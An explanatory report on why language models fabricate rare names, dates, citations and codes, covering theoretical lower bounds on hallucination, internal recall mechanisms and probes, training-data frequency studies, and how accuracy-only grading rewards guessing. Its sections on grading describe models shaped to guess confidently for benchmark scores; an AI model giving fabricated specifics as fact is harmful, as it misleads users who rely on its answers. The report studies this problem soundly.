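# Why language models invent rare names, dates, citations and codes, and whether their internal signals reveal it

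## What invented specifics are and how a model recalls a fact

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Their text is usually fluent whether or not it is true, and researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Some hallucinations concern specifics, meaning names, dates, numbers, citations and codes that are either right or wrong and that no one can work out from general knowledge. A made-up specific is a fabrication. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), notes that courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing fabricated citations.

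A user asks a chatbot for the birthday of a handball goalkeeper who played two seasons in a second division and was born on 14 March 1987. The reply "14 March 1987" is correct, while "22 August 1985" is a fabrication, though nothing in its wording shows that it is false. Replying that it doesn't know is an abstention, as is leaving the birthday field of a form empty.

The goalkeeper is imaginary, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ran much the same test with a real person in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the true date is in autumn.

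How often a model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines depends on how readily it declines as well as on what it knows. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of them, wrong on 75%, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined 52%. The two models knew about the same amount, but the newer one made roughly a third as many errors. It would still rank lower on a scoreboard that counted only right answers.

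Newer models answer more factual questions correctly but still get specifics wrong. In 2026 results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on a knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, at 67%, and an index score of 43. The index rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones, and neither rewards nor penalizes abstentions. If it is the share right minus the share wrong, about 24% of the answers were wrong and 9% were abstentions. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 1%. OpenAI points out that limited ability can make it easier to avoid errors, since a model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some has to estimate whether its answer is right.

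### False statements with other causes

A fabricated birthday has no source, unlike a popular misconception, which the model repeats from its training data, where it may appear thousands of times. Kalai and colleagues classify repeated misconceptions as "garbage in, garbage out" and treat them separately from arbitrary facts, which follow no learnable pattern and so have to be memorized.

Outdated answers are another kind of error. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, it answers Tokyo, which was correct when its data ended, instead of Paris. In another example, the model misreads a document. A user supplies a text that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the text says they took place. The model answers "Paris",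 which is factually correct but contradicts the document. In the paper's example of outright fabrication, the model describes the collection of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

Bang and colleagues would not call the Tokyo answer a hallucination, since they reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the input. This report uses the more common, broader definition, which covers any plausible falsehood. Their distinction is still a good one because the two kinds of error need different remedies. A model can avoid a fabrication by abstaining, which requires no new knowledge, but correcting an outdated answer requires newer information, for instance from a search.

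*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests a borderline case: whether a model will supply a value that is missing from a document it has just received. Such a value is a fabrication, but the rarity of facts in the training data probably has little to do with it. Miscounted letters are another borderline case, but they fall outside the definition because anyone can work out the answer by spelling the word. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, while a reasoning model from the same company worked out the correct answer by spelling the word.

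### Why the format comes before the fact

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, in which no statement is labelled true or false. Software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a piece of training text x.

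The model answers a question by repeating the same prediction for each token. Suppose the reply so far reads "She was born on". The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a likely one, such as "22", and adds it to the text. Month names now have nearly all the probability, so the software adds "August", and then a year. Each token only has to fit the text before it, and no step checks the finished date against a record.

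Tokenizers can split numeric dates into stranger pieces. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, fed the string 10271606 (27 October 1606) to several tokenizers. OLMo's split it into 10, 27, 16 and 06. Llama 3's produced 102, 716 and 06, which divides the day, 27, between two pieces. The Qwen and Gemma tokenizers split it into single digits. Heavier splitting was associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 points on uncommon dates. These tests measured reasoning about dates, so they don't show that splitting causes models to invent them. A later study, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), found only a weak link between splitting and accuracy in English, German and Chinese.

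The better explanation is how often the format and the fact each appear in the training text. The model learns what a date looks like from every date it sees, but it learns the goalkeeper's birthday only from the pages that state it. Badhe and colleagues note that the expected training signal from a fact is proportional to its frequency. A model that knows the format but nothing about her can do no better than spread its probability over the calendar. If it gives all 365 days equal probability, it always produces a valid date but is right only once in 365 times on average. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling has patterns, but OpenAI compares predicting birthdays to determining a pet's date of birth from its photograph, which an image classifier couldn't learn from any number of other pets' photographs.

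Identifiers, the strings that a register assigns to single items, combine parts that follow a pattern with parts that a model has to memorize. A DOI, the code for a published article, consists of "10.", a number for the registrant, a slash and a suffix. A model can learn the opening from any DOI and the registrant's number from the DOI of any article by the same publisher. The suffix may follow the publisher's format, but the model usually has to memorize the last digits for each article.

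In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this order of learning directly. They trained small models (44 million parameters by default) on biographies of invented people, each with a birthdate, a birthplace, a university and three other attributes, and tested them on sentences with new wording. Very early in training, the models performed exactly as well as an ideal predictor given the overall distribution of birthdates but no information about any individual. Their performance then plateaued for a period almost proportional to the number of people in the data, before the models began to attach dates to names. This order held when the team varied model size, learning rate and population, although synthetic biographies are far tidier than the web.

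In the same experiment, as soon as the models began to learn about real individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had never seen. These answers looked like the ones about people in the training data, but the models' confidence in them was somewhat lower.

### How recall works inside the model

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Each layer is one round of updating. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state, and the update is a plain sum:

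h(new) = h(old) + a + m

Here *a* comes from the attention heads, the only part of the model that can bring in information from earlier tokens, and *m* comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the correct answer, "Apple". In the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of "Beats Music" accumulates information associated with the company. Information from the words "is owned by" then moves to the final position. In the upper layers, attention heads at that position extract the attribute that fits the prompt from the hidden state of the name.

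The evidence comes from disrupting the process at chosen points. When the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. To see what the name's hidden state contained, the researchers translated it into its 50 most likely words. Close to half were words that go with the subject in Wikipedia, such as "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired" for the American football player Joe Montana. Switching off a run of early MLPs removed about 88% of this enrichment. The last step selects the correct attribute, which ranked around 1,000th in the name's hidden state on average before attention lifted it to first place. This happened in 68% of GPT-2's answers.

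GPT-2 and its relative GPT-J are old and small, so it is important to replicate these results in other models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models. Early attention heads merge the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads carry attributes to the final position. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early attention contributes more to recall than the MLPs do in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examined facts that change over time. In the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year alters the hidden state of the name, and information about the year also reaches the final position directly.

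Nearly all of this work looks at answers the model got right, so it says little about what happens when the model has no attribute to fetch. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found that the answer is a sum of contributions from several kinds of head. Some read mainly the subject. Others read mainly the relation, the part of the prompt that says which attribute is wanted, and these do not favour the subject's own attribute over others. If a prompt asked for a date connected with an unfamiliar name, the relation heads would still raise the probability of anything that looks like a date while the subject heads added little, and the model would produce some date. This is a conjecture, but it fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that the heads that fetch attributes attend less to names the model cannot recall facts about. They also found internal features that respond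 mostly to known names or mostly to unknown ones.

### Reading a signal and scoring it

The usual tool for finding such information is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Bhatia and colleagues trained one at every layer of four Qwen models to tell whether two differently written dates referred to the same day, and noted the first layer at which it beat chance. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention.

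Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case, such as a fabricated answer, above a random negative one, such as a correct answer. Suppose a detector scores five answers for how likely each is to be fabricated. The two fabricated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fabricated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best general "uncertainty" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in a small Gemma chat model separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

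Someone has to pick a cutoff before a ranking can be used to withhold answers. If the model in the example declines whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it withholds one fabrication and one correct answer and lets the other fabrication through. With a cutoff of 0.35, it withholds both fabrications and still only one correct answer. Real detectors have a worse trade-off between stopping fabrications and keeping correct answers.

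Calibration is the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often things turn out true. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed, according to OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Calibration does not prevent fabrication unless the model also abstains. A model that gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated about the goalkeeper, but it will almost certainly be wrong if it has to name a date.

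### What "rare" can mean

Researchers have no agreed definition of rare knowledge, as Badhe and colleagues found, and the studies that link rarity to fabrication count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Texts that name the entity | Match reports may name the goalkeeper hundreds of times without her birthday |
| Co-occurrences | Texts that contain both the entity and the right answer | Both can stand on one page with nothing linking them |
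| Page views | Visits to the entity's Wikipedia article | They track readers' interest, not the training text |
| Citations | Later papers that cite a given paper | Many reference lists leave out the DOI |
| Appearances of the code | Texts that contain the identifier itself | A short number also turns up in unrelated text |

These measures can give very different results. The name of a common disease appears in millions of documents, while its code in SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary, may appear in very few, so the disease is frequent by the first measure and rare by the last. The theoretical work uses another quantity, the singleton rate, which is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. Page views and citations are stand-ins, popular partly because most companies do not publish their training data. Badhe and colleagues add that no count of web text measures importance,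 since a fact that is rare on the web may be basic in materials science or contract law.

The choice of measure matters for deciding whether rarity causes fabrication or merely accompanies it. Rare names also tend to break into more tokens, and they cluster in specialist fields and in languages with little text online. Any of these factors could contribute to fabrication. The other, practical question is whether a model could use its hidden states to decline to give the goalkeeper's birthday while still giving the birthdays it has learned. This would require the hidden states to differ reliably between names the model recognizes and names it does not, or between right and wrong answers.

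## Theoretical results on why a well-trained model guesses at rare facts

### Estimating what a sample has missed

A model's training text is a sample of what people write, and some facts will be missing from it. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often those missing facts come up using only the sample, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. In a random sample of N items, the number of singletons (items that appear exactly once) divided by N approximates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item drawn will be one the sample does not contain.

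Suppose someone copies ten statements of birthdays from random web pages. Six give Einstein's birthday, two give a singer's, one gives a dentist's and one gives a goalkeeper's. The last two are singletons, meaning each is the only statement about that person, so the next statement has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. This estimate comes from removing one of the ten at random and treating it as the next draw. The removed statement is about someone absent from the other nine only if it is a singleton, which has a two in ten chance. The 20% is a share of the statements, not of the four people, half of whom appear only once.

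Ten draws are far too few for a reliable estimate. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz that, for any population, the estimate is off by at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 400 / N) in 99% of samples. This bound is 0.06 for 10,000 draws and 0.0006 for 100 million. The guarantee requires independent draws, but web pages often copy one another.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

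Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a lower limit on how often a pretrained model fabricates. In their setting, the model writes documents without a prompt, and each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary and plausible piece of information that may be true or false. One example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why.

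Kalai and Vempala make three more assumptions. The first is that the training documents contain no false factoids, and the second is that false factoids greatly outnumber true ones. The third is that nothing in the training data indicates which unseen factoids are true or likely to come up, so a learner has to treat them all alike. They call this third assumption regularity and consider it the most important. It fails for someone who eats the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model can learn the habit and predict tomorrow's lunch correctly.

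Under these assumptions, for any learning algorithm and with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration here concerns pieces of information and not tokens. Take all the factoids that the model generates with about the same probability. If the model is calibrated, their average probability in real text is the same. The distinction matters because the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it, were well calibrated word by word and mostly wrote gibberish.

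The third term is negligible for citations, because the number of plausible but non-existent references is enormous. It is large for birthdays, because each person has only 364 false ones. The term is then 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound gives no information unless more than 82% of the training statements are singletons. At this level of confidence, the 2023 theorem is therefore of little use for birthdays, the example most people now choose to explain it.

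The bound also depends on regularity. If unseen factoids are all equally likely to be true, but some true ones come up much more often than others, Kalai and Vempala can prove only a weaker bound, in which the third term is n times larger. As the training data grow, this weaker bound becomes uninformative unless false factoids outnumber true ones by far more than n to one.

The theorem's prediction depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about. Kalai and Vempala consider references different because authors advertise their work. Even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. They conclude that pretraining creates no statistical need to invent article titles, and that when models do invent them, something else must be the cause, perhaps limited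 capacity. The same reasoning doesn't automatically extend to a paper's DOI, which many of those pages leave out.

Even a corpus covering most of the web can contain many singletons, because developers remove duplicates and the web is full of unremarkable material, such as the minutes of public meetings, that nobody repeats. In many collections with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, the share of items that appear once stays constant as the collection grows. If training data follows this pattern, more of it would teach the model more facts without lowering the bound.

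*Innovation* (2026) notes that the framework does not define truth independently of the text. A fact is whatever the source of the documents can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it gives a correct birthday that Wikipedia lacks. This does not weaken the proof, but it makes the theorem awkward to test on real models, because their correct guesses would count as errors.

### From classifying statements to generating them

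The 2023 theorem leaves out prompts and the option of replying "I don't know", both of which Kalai and colleagues added in 2025. They also separated truth from the training text by allowing the valid statements to be any set that includes everything the training source can produce. They showed that generating valid text is at least as hard as a classification problem that statisticians already understand.

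Start with all plausible strings and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. A classifier has to tell which is which. In the test, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid, half the examples are valid strings, appearing as often as they do in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can sit this test, because it gives every string a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count the model as having labelled the string valid. Otherwise, count it as having labelled the string an error. Then

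err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_IIV is the share of the test that the model gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid strings. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between how often the model generates strings above the cutoff and how often those strings occur in the training text.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of failing the test. One is to accept an error. Half of the test's weight is spread evenly over |E| errors, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The model accepts an error only when its probability of generating that error is above 1/|E|, which is twice the error's weight in the test.

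The other mistake is to reject a valid string. Valid strings appear in the test at half their natural frequency, so the share of training text below the cutoff is twice the rate of these mistakes. A model with a small δ must generate below-cutoff strings about as often as they occur in that text. Very little of this output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid strings and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the below-cutoff output is errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

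The goalkeeper example from the previous section shows how tight the bound can be. If a model has to name her birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, every date falls just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_IIV is 1/2. No string is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

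Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model generated above-cutoff strings more often than they occur in the training text, it could reduce its training loss (the average of −log p(x)) by scaling all their probabilities down by a common factor. If it generated them too rarely, scaling up would help. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the absolute value of the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, the slope, and therefore δ, is zero at a minimum of the loss. The argument doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time.

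Models also make errors that have nothing to do with rarity. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. If a sentence says that someone lost it and was "completely out of", the model has only the words "out of" to predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two are equally common, it is wrong half the time, however much text it trains on. A model asked to decrypt a well-encrypted message will also fail, because the computation is too hard. An invented detail is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the true one was rare.

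### The bound for arbitrary facts

To get from the general inequality to birthdays, the 2025 paper adds a simple model of arbitrary facts. Each prompt, such as a request for a certain person's birthday, has one correct answer, which chance picks from a fixed set of possible answers, independently of all other prompts. Training examples pair prompts with responses, and every response is either the correct answer or "I don't know". For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

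err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The symbols mean the following.

- err is the probability that the model responds with a wrong answer, when prompts arrive as often as they do in the training source. Questions about Einstein count for more than questions about the goalkeeper.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N.
- N is the number of training examples, including repeats and abstentions.
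- min|E| is the number of wrong answers to whichever prompt has the fewest. For birthdays it is 364.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- δ is the calibration gap, as before, with the cutoff at 1/min|E|.

The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unlucky sample.

If sr is 0.20 and N is 100 million, the two terms subtracted from sr are 2/364, or 0.0055, and (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or 0.0146. That leaves about 0.18, so a model with no calibration gap gives a wrong birthday at least about 18% of the time. With less data, the second term, which accounts for unlucky samples, grows and lowers this bound.

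| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on err, before δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

An error rate can't be negative, so the bound in the first row is no constraint. With a singleton rate of 0.20, the bound rises above zero only at about 327,000 examples. A whole training corpus has enough examples, but applying the theorem to a narrow class of facts, such as the codes of one clinical vocabulary, means counting only the examples in that class, and there may well be too few. The bound also gives no information for yes-or-no questions, where min|E| is 1 and the second term alone is 2. Errors may still be common in both cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum rate.

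The singleton rate enters the proof through prompts that the algorithm has never seen answered. Since the algorithm has learned nothing about their answers, the proof can treat each answer as chosen at random after training. Every candidate is then equally likely to be right, so the Is-It-Valid classifier does no better than chance on these prompts, an error rate of one half. The proof doubles this rate to 1, so the total equals the share of answered prompts that are new to the model, called the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate then replaces the missing mass with the singleton rate.

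Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that nearly attains the bound. It memorizes every answer in the training data. For a new prompt, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. In the example, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the lowest possible error rate for a calibrated model is between 18% and 20.1%.

The paper states that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect base models, meaning models that have only been through pretraining, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The hallucinated facts need not be the ones that appear once, called singletons. The ideal algorithm gets every singleton right and makes errors only on people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. The singletons are used to estimate how many such people there are. The theorem therefore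 does not show that a model is more likely to fabricate a fact that appeared once in its training data than one that appeared fifty times. That may well be true of real models, which do not memorize all their training data, but it takes experiments to establish it.

The paper's simplifications mostly make its bound too low. Real training text contains errors, people can state a fact in many ways, and users ask questions that differ from the training examples. According to the paper, each of these should add errors. The assumption that answers are arbitrary can instead make the bound too high. When part of an answer is predictable, such as the registrant's number in a DOI, a model can do better than chance on items it has never seen, and the theorem applies only to the arbitrary part.

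### How a model can escape the bound

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never fabricates, but it is consistent with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues because its δ is large. Vempala raised this apparent counterexample in a 2025 talk on their work, just after stating the theorem in its rough form. Suppose that 95% of the training examples give an answer and 5% abstain. The model puts all its probability on "I don't know", which is above the cutoff, so above-cutoff responses make up 100% of its output but only 5% of the training data. The gap between the two, δ, is 0.95, which lowers the bound to far below zero.

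A model that only repeats its training documents word for word makes no errors either, if the documents are true. It assigns zero probability to facts outside its sample, although they make up about 20% of new text in the running example. As long as possible errors outnumber training documents, its δ is about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues also describe a useful system that avoids errors, a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. They use it to reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem instead rules out a model that never errs and is also calibrated to text full of arbitrary facts.

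Chatbots are trained further after pretraining, and this post-training often makes calibration worse. The theorem therefore barely constrains their error rate. In the example, a δ of 0.18 is enough to reduce the lower bound to zero, so the error rate could be zero or very high. A model can lose calibration by abstaining more or by becoming more confident in its guesses, and δ does not distinguish the two. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately making models miscalibrated, though they found that the weights of the bound's terms varied considerably with the model and the data. According to Vempala, there is no theoretical obstacle to post-training reducing the error rate to zero.

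The theorem also doesn't imply that fabrications are hard to detect. If the ideal algorithm has seen a person, it puts all the probability it doesn't reserve for abstaining on one date. If it hasn't, it spreads the same amount over 365 dates, so anyone who could read its probabilities could pick out the guesses. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about studies that detect hallucinations from a model's weights or token probabilities. They see no conflict, since even an extremely capable model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text.

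### Why grading rewards guesses

Abstaining is easy in principle, and Kalai and colleagues attribute chatbots' failure to do it more often to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at the goalkeeper's birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Under this grading, a guess never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right.

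Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded in this way. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, and the rubric may place an "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, which further rewards guessing.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

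q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. A target of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, a target of 0.75 makes it 3 (the preprint has 2, a slip), and a target of 0.9 makes it 9. A target of zero brings back ordinary grading. Penalties for wrong answers are nothing new, as several Indian entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT used them. The paper's two additions are to announce the penalty in each question and to put it into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs.

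OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. How the two models compare depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. The table gives their scores under the proposed rule.

| Confidence target | Penalty per error | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
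|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for an error is below about 0.04 points. At a penalty of 1 point, both models score worse than one that abstains on every question, since even gpt-5-thinking-mini is right on only 46% of the questions it attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to both models because nobody had told them about a penalty.

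The paper therefore recommends stating the target openly. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do well at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers, which the paper calls behavioural calibration. An examiner can test for this by raising the target and checking whether errors fall, without asking the model for a numerical probability. The paper leaves open whether existing models would pass.

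*Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, makes the argument about grading and comes with an experiment on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its code, the experiment covers Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. In one condition, the prompt states the scoring rule. In the other, it contains only the question, so the answers are the same at every penalty and only the score changes. If models respond to incentives as the proposal requires, they should abstain more in the first condition as the penalty rises. The experiment also includes a simple remedy, which is to ask each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree.

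The mathematics of this second argument is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and the conclusion depends on the claim that developers shape their models to do well on leaderboards. In OpenAI's announcement, they grant that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Counting how benchmarks grade does not measure how strongly the grading influences training. The SimpleQA experiment changes only the instructions to finished models. A direct test would train two copies of a model with different scoring rules and compare their errors.

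### Objections to the proposal

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, is more willing to accept the explanation of why models guess than the proposed remedy. In an essay for The Conversation, described in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Xing argues that users like confident answers and would soon leave a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. That may be right about consumers, but the proposal doesn't fix the rate at 30%. A company could set the target t low for casual questions and high for medical ones. The comparison should also include what users get instead of an abstention, which from o4-mini was usually a wrong answer.

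Xing also objects that working out whether an answer is reliable takes more computation than guessing. Cheaper chips would not remove the difference, according to the closing part of the essay, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, in Live Science. Xing grants that the extra expense is worthwhile and even necessary in some fields. In OpenAI's announcement, Kalai and colleagues partly answer the objection by arguing that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. Their own remedy of asking twice does not help their case, because it roughly doubles the computation for every answer. The objection would be much weaker if a model could read its confidence from computations it already performs.

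Letting models search for facts helps, but it does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some models come close to 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA. But some questions have no findable answer, and when a search finds nothing, accuracy-only grading still favours a guess. They argue that adding more tests for hallucinations would not change this, because a handful of such tests counts for little beside hundreds that reward guessing.

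Kalai and his coauthors concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It treats a date that is off by a day the same as one that is off by a decade. The simplest way to apply their definitions to a long biography is to count the whole text as an error if it contains a single falsehood. A vaguer but true reply, such as "sometime in autumn" for Kalai's birthday, does not fit naturally into any of the three categories, though it is more useful than an abstention and less likely to be wrong than an exact date.

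## Training-data studies of how exposure turns into knowledge

Experiments have to establish whether a model gets a fact wrong more often when it has seen the fact less often, because the theorem of Kalai and colleagues does not settle this. To test it, researchers need to know what text the model was trained on. Some use the few large models whose developers published the training text, and count how often each fact appears in it. Others write the training text themselves to control how often each fact appears.

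### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To do this for thousands of questions, they ran an entity linker, a program that identifies which person, place or thing a piece of text refers to, over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks.

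Accuracy rose with the number of relevant training documents. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the 176-billion-parameter version of BLOOM was right 25% of the time when about 10 documents were relevant and over 55% of the time when about 10,000 were, an average gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

A document can mention both Dante and Florence without stating that he was born there. The researchers read 300 of the documents their method had picked out and found that a third contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Ten "relevant" documents may therefore include only about three that state the fact. The curve also starts at one document, because the team dropped every question with a count of zero, reasoning that the linker had probably made a mistake. The study therefore has no data on facts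 missing from the training text, which are the facts the theorem is about.

Accuracy also correlated with the number of documents that name Dante, and with the number that name Florence. But both correlations disappeared among questions with fewer than five joint mentions. Accuracy apparently depends on how often the subject and the answer appear together, rather than on how famous either of them is.

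Questions about rare facts are not hard to understand. Kandpal and colleagues found that people with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend when the prompt included the right paragraph. Rare facts could still be harder to memorize for some reason other than the number of documents, for instance because rare names break into more tokens.

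### Retraining without the documents

To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. The first run used all of C4, a large collection of web pages. For the second, they grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), picked 100 from each group, and deleted every document relevant to any of them, about 30% of the collection. The retrained model did much worse on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had only a few, because the original model already did poorly on them.

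The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly weaker in general, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of deleting documents. A generally weaker model would also lose accuracy mainly on questions that the first model could answer. The team looked only at questions whose documents it had deleted, and comparing them with questions whose documents remained would have separated the two effects. Still, the drop was large and the general weakness slight, so the deletions probably caused most of it.

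The experiment also deleted all of a question's documents at once. It therefore shows that a model needs relevant documents, but it doesn't show that a model learns a fact better from 1,000 of them than from 100. The evidence for the shape of the curve is still only correlational.

These errors are not necessarily fabrications. The prompt contained four questions with answers, then a fifth question for the model to answer, with no invitation to decline. Any reply that didn't exactly match an accepted answer counted as wrong, so the errors could include invented names, common misconceptions, and correct answers in a form missing from the answer key.

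### Popularity, retrieval and newer models

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the widely used PopQA test, used popularity instead of document counts. According to Kandpal and colleagues, the study found that accuracy was highly correlated with a subject's popularity on Wikipedia, and that retrieval, meaning a search whose results go into the prompt, improved answers about obscure subjects. This correlation is weaker evidence than the document counts because popularity is only a stand-in for how rare a subject is.

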